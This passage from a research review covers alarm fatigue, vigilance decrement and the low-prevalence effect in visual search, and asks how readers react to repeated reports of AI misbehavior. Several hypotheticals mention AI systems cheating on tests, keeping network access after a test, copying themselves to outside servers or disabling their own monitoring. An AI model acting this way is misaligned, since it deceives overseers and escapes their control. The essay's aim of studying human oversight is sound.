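In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each container against perfectly accurate data. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students whose alarms were false nine times in ten still checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored 90 percent or more. They made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms, compared with 87 percent for students whose alarms were right nine times in ten, who often acted without checking. The first group was unwilling to accept a 10 percent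 risk of a miss, while the second readily accepted a 10 percent risk of acting on a false alarm, even though both errors carried the same point penalty.

Checking the alarms took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, but this didn't bring back the cry-wolf effect, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms. Adding another task in a fourth experiment did change how people responded. People who seem to have stopped caring about alarms may therefore be unable to check which ones are real without neglecting other work.

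### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also affects people when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested distinguishing compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, not acting while it is silent. A nurse who relies on a monitor stays with her other patients until it sounds instead of repeatedly checking on the monitored patient.

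In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. False alarms should then weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. But Meyer's own participants adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of the 80 test trials, the gauge failed by going out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, and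 a fourth group's missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

Misses affected only reliance: students whose aid missed failures tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, but they answered alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). False alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to answer a real alarm, and they tracked poorly even before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses (not a statistically significant difference) and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups.

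One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that a false alarm is obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. People may then judge the whole system unreliable without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports eye-tracking results that fit this explanation. Frequent false alarms drew people's gaze toward the gauges and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

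These students could read the gauge for themselves, so their sensitivity could differ between groups. Their d′ was 3.20 with the perfect aid, 3.03 with no aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures and 2.04 with the aid that gave false alarms. Their criterion did not differ significantly. In the false-alarm group, d′ seems to have fallen mainly because students believed the aid too often, which is close to the opposite of alarm fatigue. They still reported 93 percent of the real failures, compared with 96 percent for those with the perfect aid, but they also accepted 35 percent of the aid's false alarms, which gave them a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent. The cry-wolf effect was that they took an extra second or so to respond, which Dixon and colleagues attribute to double-checking the gauge.

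Other experiments disagree about whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on the other task, and concluded that it was systems prone to misses that harmed performance. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who received the most false alarms relied completely on the green light, but they also had the fewest misses, which could have hidden a small loss of reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested directly whether reliance and compliance are independent, and Manzey and colleagues count the results among the evidence that they are not.

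### From the laboratory to the ward

Laboratory experiments provide strong evidence that unreliable alarms cause weaker responses, because the experimenters control the alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. According to *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*, a press release carried by PR Newswire and InsuranceNewsNet, 354 people took part. Raising the share of false alarms among the recommendations to salt from 64 to 68 percent was enough to make participants trust the advice less and follow it less often, an effect LeClerc and Joslyn call moderate.

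People may adjust to unreliable alarms differently in a laboratory than at work. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could lose at most a bonus of eight euros, and a miss was penalized no more heavily than a false alarm. The main test lasted about 26 minutes, which is long enough to learn how reliable an alarm is but too short to show much about the effects of years of false alarms.

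The participants also had unusually good information. The students in Illinois saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, and those in Berlin had the buzzer during practice and then the table of true figures. After practice alone, the Berlin students' estimates of the detector's performance were already close to correct. Nurses and readers of reports about AI misbehavior get no such practice or table. Emergencies are also rarer outside the laboratory. The worst alarm in the Berlin experiments was right one time in ten, whereas about one in a hundred alarms on the children's ward required action.

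## Vigilance experiments: why detection falls during a long watch

In the alarm experiments, a light or sound prompted the students to look. Watching for a rare signal without an alarm is harder, and people detect fewer signals as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Since the early 1960s, they have argued about whether watchers come to require more evidence before reporting a signal or become less able to tell a signal from everything else.

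### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the job in a laboratory. Watchers followed a thin line that moved around a blank white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. In his results, published in 1948, detections fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that.

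Mackworth also tried several remedies, which Klein and Feltmate summarize. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging watchers to be especially attentive had no effect. Watchers could recover quickly, so the decline was not a lasting loss of their ability to see a double jump.

For about fifteen years, most researchers counted only how many signals people detected, and a few also timed the responses. Klein and Feltmate point out that a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity should each reduce hits and slow responses, so neither measure could show why detection fell.

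### Stricter criterion or falling d′

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent introduced signal detection theory to the study of vigilance at a symposium in 1961. Another participant reported that watchers made more correct detections and fewer false alarms as they practiced from day to day, and supposed that Broadbent would call this a stricter criterion. Broadbent disagreed, explaining that practice had moved the signal and noise curves further apart. But he suspected that the decline during a single watch came from a change in the criterion.

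Two papers in 1963 disagreed about why detection falls during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that watchers had become stricter about reporting signals. However, the hit rate in their study did not fall, so there was no decrement to explain. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where a watcher's reluctance to say yes makes no difference.

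Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. After every flash, the watchers said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate think this highly unlikely because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ ranging from 3 down to 1. The d′ for the flash task was in the middle of that range.

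Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied how common the signals were. Watchers saw a row of six disks every two seconds. The signal was one disk slightly larger than the rest, and it appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows, depending on the group. Where signals were more common, people made more hits and more false alarms, as the theory predicts for a more lenient criterion. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall as the watch went on. The criterion became stricter, especially where signals were rare, while d′ did not change.

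By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, could draw on about thirty further applications of the theory to vigilance, about half of them in industry. He concluded that researchers could not assume a loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion often explained the whole fall in detections and nearly always explained part of it. Statistically significant drops in sensitivity (d′) were about 20 percent.

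### Fast events and a remembered standard

In the remaining studies, d′ had fallen. Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published tasks by their features and found that sensitivity declined in those where events came 2.5 seconds or less apart and the watcher also had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. They called tasks that require this comparison from memory "successive". In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once.

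Parasuraman compared two listening tasks in 1979. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for one with a tone inside it. In the successive task, they heard a repeated tone and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Listeners rated their confidence after each sound, so Parasuraman could trace ROC curves. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, but d′ declined only in the successive task at the faster rate.

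The taxonomy also fits the earlier results. Broadbent and Gregory's watchers had to remember how bright an ordinary flash was, but the flashes came slowly. Baddeley and Colquhoun's disks came fast, but the larger disk appeared next to five others. Neither task combined speed with memory, and d′ did not fall in either.

It did not hold up so neatly in a larger collection of studies. See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) gathered 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions between them, and calculated how far sensitivity fell from the first period of the watch to the last. The average effect was 0.71. This is a standardized figure, the fall divided by a measure of the variation in the scores, and not a drop of 0.71 in d′. In the vast majority of conditions the change was a decline. For signals that consisted of a physical change, such as in brightness or loudness,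 the average effects that Klein and Feltmate reproduce were these:

| | Slow events | Fast events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison within the display | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Comparison with memory | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |

On Parasuraman's account, only the bottom right-hand cell should show a sizeable loss. The largest loss is in the top left-hand cell, though it is based on only seven conditions. Speed did matter in the bottom row, where See and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a loss close to zero for the slowest events and about 1.0 for the fastest. They concluded that watchers suffer a genuine loss of discrimination in a wide variety of tasks, and for the next twenty years many researchers treated the vigilance decrement as mainly a loss of sensitivity.

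### The lure words

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of this evidence was uninterpretable. Modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity.

To show the effect, they designed a task with more room for mistakes. People watched words flash on a screen for a fifth of a second each and pressed a key for any four-legged animal, such as a llama or a squirrel. In the standard version, ten words in every hundred were targets and the other ninety were things like "apple" and "phone". In the other version, ten of those ninety were lures, which were animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". People often pressed the key for a lure by mistake.

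When Thomson and colleagues analyzed all the responses together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter about reporting a target over the twelve minutes. People still became stricter when the analysis compared only targets with lures, where false alarms were common enough to decline, but they no longer showed a loss of sensitivity.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied with a long list of objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They pointed out, among other things, that participants did the task online, wherever and with whomever they liked, and that it lasted twelve minutes, while a typical vigilance task lasts from half an hour to several hours. They also argued that judging the meaning of words may differ from judging brightness or loudness, which most of the earlier research had tested.

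Fraulini and colleagues' more fundamental objection is to the analysis. Ordinary words, lures and targets form three distributions instead of two, so there are two cutoffs to place and three sensitivities to measure. Thomson and colleagues measured only one of the three sensitivities and left out the ordinary words, which made up most of the stimuli. Fraulini and colleagues also noted that a false-alarm rate near zero distorts measures of the criterion as well as sensitivity. Such a low rate makes the evidence for lost sensitivity weak, but it doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same.

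The same five critics, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), then ran the experiment themselves with 130 students in a quiet laboratory. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* reports that the students became stricter over time, as the online participants had. Their sensitivity rose, whether measured by d′ or A′, and so did their sensitivity in the comparison of targets with lures. These results greatly weaken the objection about online testing, at least for this task. The rise is odd, though, and the students may have been learning as they went which animals to watch for. Such improvement from practice could hide a loss from the long watch. Claypoole and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about vigilance in general from the lure comparison.

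### Lapses of attention

Both sides of this argument assumed that people were watching. Jerison and Pickett had already pointed out in 1963 that a watcher also decides repeatedly whether to look at the display at all. As with the nurse who doesn't notice some of her alarms, such lapses show up in the standard formulas as a mixture of a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. Forced choice can't separate lapses from lost sensitivity either, because a watcher who wasn't looking has to guess, and her score falls just as it would if she had looked and been unable to tell. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result is therefore good evidence against a pure change of criterion, but weaker evidence against lapses.

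Researchers can separate the three causes by varying the strength of the signal. They plot the share of yes responses against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. If the watcher becomes stricter, the whole curve shifts toward stronger signals. If she loses sensitivity, the curve becomes less steep, because her answers depend less on signal strength. If she lapses more often, the top of the curve drops, because she misses some signals that anyone looking would detect.

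McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves for the first and last parts of a watch by 99 young adults. By the end, the watchers were stricter about reporting a signal, less sensitive and more prone to lapses.

Later studies have given little support to the loss of sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the study online and found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence, the weakest grade, for lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication and also attributed most of the decrement to criterion and lapses.

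Lapses can easily be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, as a reanalysis of a different task shows. In that task, people respond to a row of arrows and must notice when the middle arrow is slightly too high or too low. An earlier analysis of a large set of results had found a highly significant fall in A′, a measure of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues fitted psychometric curves to the results of 553 people, and in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (2023) they report a stricter criterion and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity, so the lapses had caused the apparent loss. The researchers suggest that McCarley and Yamani's watchers did have a real loss, but of their memory of the standard and not their ability to see. A watcher who has to remember how wide a normal gap is may remember it less exactly after a while, which would fit Parasuraman's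 finding that memory matters.

McCarley, working with a larger group, has since come to think that sensitivity holds steady. For *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), they had 356 people watch pairs of small marks and report when the gap between them was wider than a set value. The pairs appeared 40 times a minute in flickering visual noise, conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity. The researchers found decisive evidence against such a loss. Participants instead became stricter about saying yes, lapsed more often and made fewer random yes responses. The researchers also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and found that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a badly specified statistical model. The new result is hard to dismiss because the task was fast and depended on a remembered standard, so it met both of Parasuraman's conditions.

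Lapses do not fully explain the decline in detection either. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge every picture in a stream as short or long, so that a failure to answer could be distinguished from a judgment. The criterion rose while d′ stayed level. Failures to answer also became more common, but they did not account for the rise in criterion.

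Drifting attention would explain why a telephone call helped Mackworth's watchers, and perhaps why feedback did. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested feedback on 595 students, who had to press a key when they saw a zero among forward and backward Ds. After each of five blocks, there was a ten-second pause in which half the students saw their accuracy for the block and the other half saw only that the block was over. d′ fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback and by about 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, and seeing an accuracy score is unlikely to restore a depleted mental resource, so Robison and colleagues argue that the students without feedback had let their attention wander rather than simply used up such a resource. If so, lapses of attention may account for part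 of the measured fall in d′.

### Why watchers become stricter

Signal detection theory describes a change of criterion but doesn't explain why it happens. Craig proposed in 1978 that the criterion changes because people begin a watch by overestimating how common signals are. They respond too often, learn that signals are rarer than they thought, and cut back until they respond about as often as signals occur. Bliss and colleagues saw the same pattern, called probability matching, in people answering alarms.

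Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 2 sees 1,000 events, of which 100 are signals. With a neutral criterion, she catches 84 signals and makes about 143 false alarms, which is well over two responses for every signal. To bring that down to one response per signal, she has to move her criterion from 1 to about 1.7. She then catches about 62 signals and makes about 40 false alarms. Her hit rate has dropped by more than twenty percentage points, as in a typical vigilance decrement, but her d′ is still 2 and she makes about half as many errors.

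Klein and Feltmate report that Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern. It also fits Baddeley and Colquhoun's result that watchers tightened their criterion most when signals were rare, since that is when their first guess about the signal rate would be furthest off. Fraulini and colleagues object that Craig regarded probability matching as an unfortunate result of poor training, so it may not be typical of people who know from the start how rare the signals are. The account also doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. A ring in the middle of a watch gives the watcher no information about how common signals are, so it shouldn't undo this kind of correction, though it could well end a daydream.

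Correcting a mistaken estimate is sensible, but matching the number of responses to the number of signals ignores how bad a miss is. In the example, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion the watcher started with was the best one. Her correction makes her more accurate overall, but she does her job worse because she misses more signals.

### How much sensitivity is really lost

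Reviewing 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate argue that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact of very low false-alarm rates or of lapses, so the large average loss in See and colleagues' collection does not show how much discrimination people lose. But they also consider it unwarranted to deny that watchers ever lose sensitivity, and they point out that Thomson and colleagues passed over large parts of the literature. They recommend redoing the classification of tasks that Parasuraman and See and colleagues began, using methods that rule out the artifacts. The 2026 results strengthen the case for criterion shifts and lapses over sensitivity loss, though they come from a small number of tasks.

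It is also unclear how often the decrement occurs outside the laboratory. Hancock has argued that experimenters create it by forcing people to keep a watch they would never choose. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, and cite studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did decline. They also mention a study of people reading mammograms, whose sensitivity did not fall as they went on, perhaps because missing a cancer matters more than missing a double jump. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays until somebody finds it. A hospital alarm often keeps sounding until the patient recovers or a nurse arrives, so a nurse late in her shift often has longer to notice it than Mackworth's watchers, who had one brief chance at each signal.

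A watch lasts minutes or hours, so it is a loose model for public attitudes, which change over years. Someone who reads about AI misbehavior every few weeks gets far more rest between reports than the half hour that restored Mackworth's watchers, so that kind of tiredness can't build up from one report to the next. A correction like Craig's could build up, because people remember how often things happen. A reader who at first expected most reports of deception to lead to serious harm, and saw that few did, might come to require more evidence, and rest would not reverse that. The comparison is still limited, because experimenters tell watchers exactly what counts as a signal and keep the signals the same throughout. News readers have to work out for themselves what a serious incident looks like while AI systems keep changing.

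## Searching for rare targets

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, a radiologist can study a mammogram for as long as she needs, but she is still more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Reports of AI misbehavior are more like mammograms than Mackworth's clock, because a report remains available and the reader decides how thoroughly to examine it.

### Tools among other objects

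Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked at pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase, and said whether any of the objects was a tool. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

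The experimenters used students and other non-experts because studying rare targets takes many pictures. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that volunteers could work through 2,000 pictures at low prevalence, which nobody could ask of a busy radiologist. False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target, though Wolfe adds that the change of criterion is "not the whole story".

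### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that a searcher has two thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence she needs before she calls an object a target, and the quitting threshold is how long she searches before she answers that no target is present. When targets are rare, she needs more evidence about each object and gives up sooner.

The second change can cause misses without the first. Suppose a bag holds 20 objects, one of which is a gun, and a screener looks at them one at a time in random order. When she looks at a gun, she recognizes it 95 percent of the time, and she mistakes a harmless object for a gun once in 200 looks. At first she examines 18 objects before giving up. After weeks of harmless bags she examines only 12, so she never looks at the gun in 40 percent of the bags that contain one, compared with 10 percent before. Her hit rate falls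 from 87 to 59 percent, even though she still recognizes a gun 95 percent of the time when she looks at it. Both hit rates include a few bags that she stops because she mistakes a harmless object for a gun.

Her false-alarm rate also falls, from about 9 to 6 percent, because she looks at fewer harmless objects that she could mistake for guns. By the standard formulas, d′ then drops from 2.5 to 1.8 and c rises from 0.1 to 0.7. These figures are as misleading as those for the nurse who didn't notice some of her alarms.

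Searchers who give up early may be using their effort sensibly. If each bag holds 20 objects and half of the bags contain a gun, the first object a screener looks at has a 1 in 40 chance of being the gun. If only one bag in a hundred contains a gun, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000, but looking takes just as much effort. Wolfe compares searchers to berry pickers, who do best when they leave a bush once it yields less than the average for the field. He also points out that this habit could be harmful in a radiology clinic, because missing a few tumors matters much more than missing a few berries.

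Eye tracking can help separate the two thresholds, since a searcher who never looked at the target can't have misjudged it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarizes studies in which radiologists never looked closely at more than a third of the cancers they missed. It also cites an experiment by Peltier and Becker as evidence that incomplete search causes most misses of rare targets. But *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes work by Godwin and colleagues, who found that people were also more likely to miss a rare target after looking straight at it. Both thresholds therefore seem to move when targets are rare.

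A more basic limitation of the quitting threshold is that it applies to a picture the searcher can finish with. Someone who monitors a constantly changing display has no obvious point at which to quit, yet the low-prevalence effect occurs there too. The title of a 2024 paper gives its conclusion about the cause: *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search*.

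### The combined evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for targets that appeared in 1 to 30 percent of displays and for targets that appeared in 40 to 60 percent. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. A negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

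For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95 percent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is a very large effect. The researchers also calculated that the result of a new study should fall between −3.50 and −0.10, an entirely negative range. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so the small average loss when targets were rare was not statistically significant.

The nearly level d′ is hard to explain if early quitting is the main cause of the effect. In the example of the gun, early quitting lowered d′ by 0.7, and an average loss that large should show up in 62 comparisons. Perhaps most searchers tighten the identification threshold much more than they shorten the search. A statistical correction may also have hidden some of the loss. When a searcher made no false alarms, Caruso and colleagues used the usual correction, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent after 100 displays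 without a target but only 0.03 percent after 1,900. Low-prevalence conditions usually have many more displays without a target, so the correction could have inflated d′ in those conditions.

In studies where searchers were told after every display whether they were right, the criterion shift was 0.97 larger than in studies without feedback, though the interval for that difference (0.08 to 1.86) only just excludes zero. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that "no" was correct, which strengthens the searcher's expectation that the next answer will also be no. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. But experiments that varied feedback directly, with people looking for cancerous blood cells or road hazards, also suggest that feedback increases the shift. Summary feedback at the end of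 each block of trials had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from one publication.

If feedback strengthens the effect, laboratory studies may overstate its size in settings where people seldom learn whether they were right. Searchers who get no feedback may keep their old criterion, and in some classification tasks people even become more lenient.

The average of −1.80 may also overstate the shift, because smaller, less precise studies tended to report larger shifts. This pattern can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier explanation, and that unpublished results could hardly reverse so large an effect. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but their argument gives less reason to trust its exact size. They also had to leave out more than half of about 140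 eligible comparisons because the necessary data were missing.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and few had them in less than 1 percent. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and guns at airport checkpoints are even rarer. The criterion shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence, so it could be larger in real screening, but the experiments provide little direct evidence at such low rates.

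### Mammograms in a working clinic

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the regular screening caseload of a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Only one radiologist read each added case, and none of the 14 who took part reported recognizing one. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50 percent.

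In the clinic, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases. In the session with many cancers, they missed 12 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent. Only the difference in misses was statistically significant. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to trained readers, since all six rereaders found seven of them and at least one rereader found each of the other eight.

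From these rates, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the reading session, while the criterion, c, fell from 0.16 to −0.28. Most of the change looks like a shift in criterion. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could be due to chance, and pooling 14 radiologists with different criteria would also have lowered the clinic's d′.

The two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm as well as in prevalence. In the clinic, flagging a healthy mammogram means calling a worried woman back for more tests, while in the reading session it had no consequences for anybody. Signal detection theory therefore predicts a more lenient criterion in the reading session, even if cancer is equally common in both settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.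 That is a reasonable argument about effort, but it doesn't account for the different consequences of a false alarm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have run the ideal experiment, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

Whether the clinic's criterion was too strict depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Suppose the study's rates applied to 10,000 ordinary patients, 35 of whom have cancer. If readers were as lenient as they were in the session, they would find about six more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. That would be an improvement if missing a cancer is more than about 110 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, and many people would accept that trade.

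### Very rare items

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. That was enough data to study targets far rarer than any laboratory could. Of the 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 appeared in less than 0.15 percent of bags. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found those 30 only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags.

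A general habit of answering no can't explain this, because half of the bags contained something forbidden, as Mitroff pointed out in a comment quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. Players often found forbidden items but missed the kinds that rarely appeared. Quitting the search early would not explain this alone either, unless players left the rare items until last. However, the players were not professional screeners, and the items differed in size and shape as well as frequency, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

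This result is a reason to look at the prevalence of each type of AI misbehavior separately. Reports of misbehavior may be common overall while reports of one kind, such as a system copying itself to an outside server, remain very rare. A reader who often finds worrying reports could still overlook the rare kind.

### When the effect does not appear

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, did not find that people missed rare targets more often. They showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung scans each. Half of the scans contained one of three abnormalities. The most common was a bulla, a usually harmless air pocket. The other two were a cancer and a ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer. The percentages in the body of the table are miss rates.

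| | Bulla (40% of scans) | Ground-glass nodule (8%) | Cancer (2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices' misses rose as the targets became rarer, but the differences were not significant. With ten people and 40 cancers each, this is weak evidence against the effect. The radiologists missed the rare, serious abnormalities significantly less often than the common, harmless one. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that experts who know how serious a lesion is are better at avoiding misses. Telling people that a rare target matters may not be enough. In an earlier experiment that Nakashima and colleagues cite, novices given that instruction still missed many rare targets.

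The task may also have made people less likely to miss rare abnormalities. They had to press a different key for each abnormality, which makes it harder to get into the habit of answering no. The abnormalities were easy to see, and each scan disappeared after a second at most, so quitting early saved little time. Radiologists also often leave a bulla out of their reports even when they find one, so some of their "misses" may have come from that habit.

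### Readers who stop early

The two-threshold account suggests that people may react less to AI misbehavior because they stop looking sooner, which is easy to confuse with lost sensitivity. Suppose a safety researcher has read fifty reports of AI systems cheating on tests, none of which led to harm. The next report begins like the others, so she reads only the summary and misses a note on page 30 that the system kept its access to a company's network after the test. If a colleague had shown her that page, she would have been as alarmed as she would have been two years earlier. She can still recognize a serious case, but her lower quitting threshold made her stop reading before she found one.

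A reader who responds to fewer serious reports may still know what is serious, but her reactions alone don't show whether she does. A better test would give some readers the whole report and others only the important passage. If those who see only the passage react strongly and those with the whole report do not, the problem is in finding the passage. When a survey sets out the facts of an incident in two sentences, respondents don't have to search for them, so the survey could find no decline in concern even if people had almost stopped reading the reports.

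The cases that readers catch might also affect when they quit searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) point out in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that searchers outside the laboratory often know only about the targets they found. Their experiments indicate that the average time to find a target influences how long people search when there is none. If finding targets quickly makes people quit sooner, a reader who had caught only serious cases that were obvious from the headline would learn to stop reading there.

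A report about AI has many readers, while a screening mammogram may have only one or two. Extra readers can help, as in the Boston study, where six rereaders between them found every cancer that the clinic had missed. They may add little to the scrutiny of a report, because nearly all readers start at the beginning, and if most stop after the summary, they will miss the same later pages.

### Targets that nobody has described

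The volunteers who searched for tools in these experiments and the radiologists who searched for cancers knew what their targets looked like. Airport screeners are a partial exception. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists "an unknown target set" among their difficulties, because a homemade bomb can take many forms. But screeners train on X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives, and many airports add pictures of threats to the X-ray images of real bags, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines.

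Nobody can compile a similar set of pictures for the first signs of a serious AI failure. Specialists can describe some signs in advance, such as a system that disables its own monitoring, but they disagree about how much an incident in a test reveals about later behavior. A reader could study every page of a report with an entirely lenient criterion and still not realize which detail mattered. The two-threshold account explains little about this kind of miss, because both thresholds depend on the reader having a description of the target to compare things with.

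A search can go very badly when the target is unexpected. In an experiment Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched a stack of lung scans for small, round, white nodules. He and his colleagues had added a picture of a large, black gorilla to the scans, and only four of the radiologists reported it. More time or a more lenient criterion for nodules might not have helped the other twenty, since they were looking for something else.

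## Setting a criterion without learning the outcome

A nurse soon learns how her patients fared, so she can lower her criterion for responding to an alarm after a few misses, or raise it after too many wasted trips. Nobody can adjust a criterion this way for an event that has never happened. The formula for the best criterion requires a base rate and a measure of how much harm a miss would do. No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that safety researchers fear, so there are no past cases for estimating either number. People still have to decide how seriously to take each report of misbehavior.

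### Widening and narrowing a category

People's standards may drift with what they happen to see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6 percent, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who kept seeing the original share did not change.

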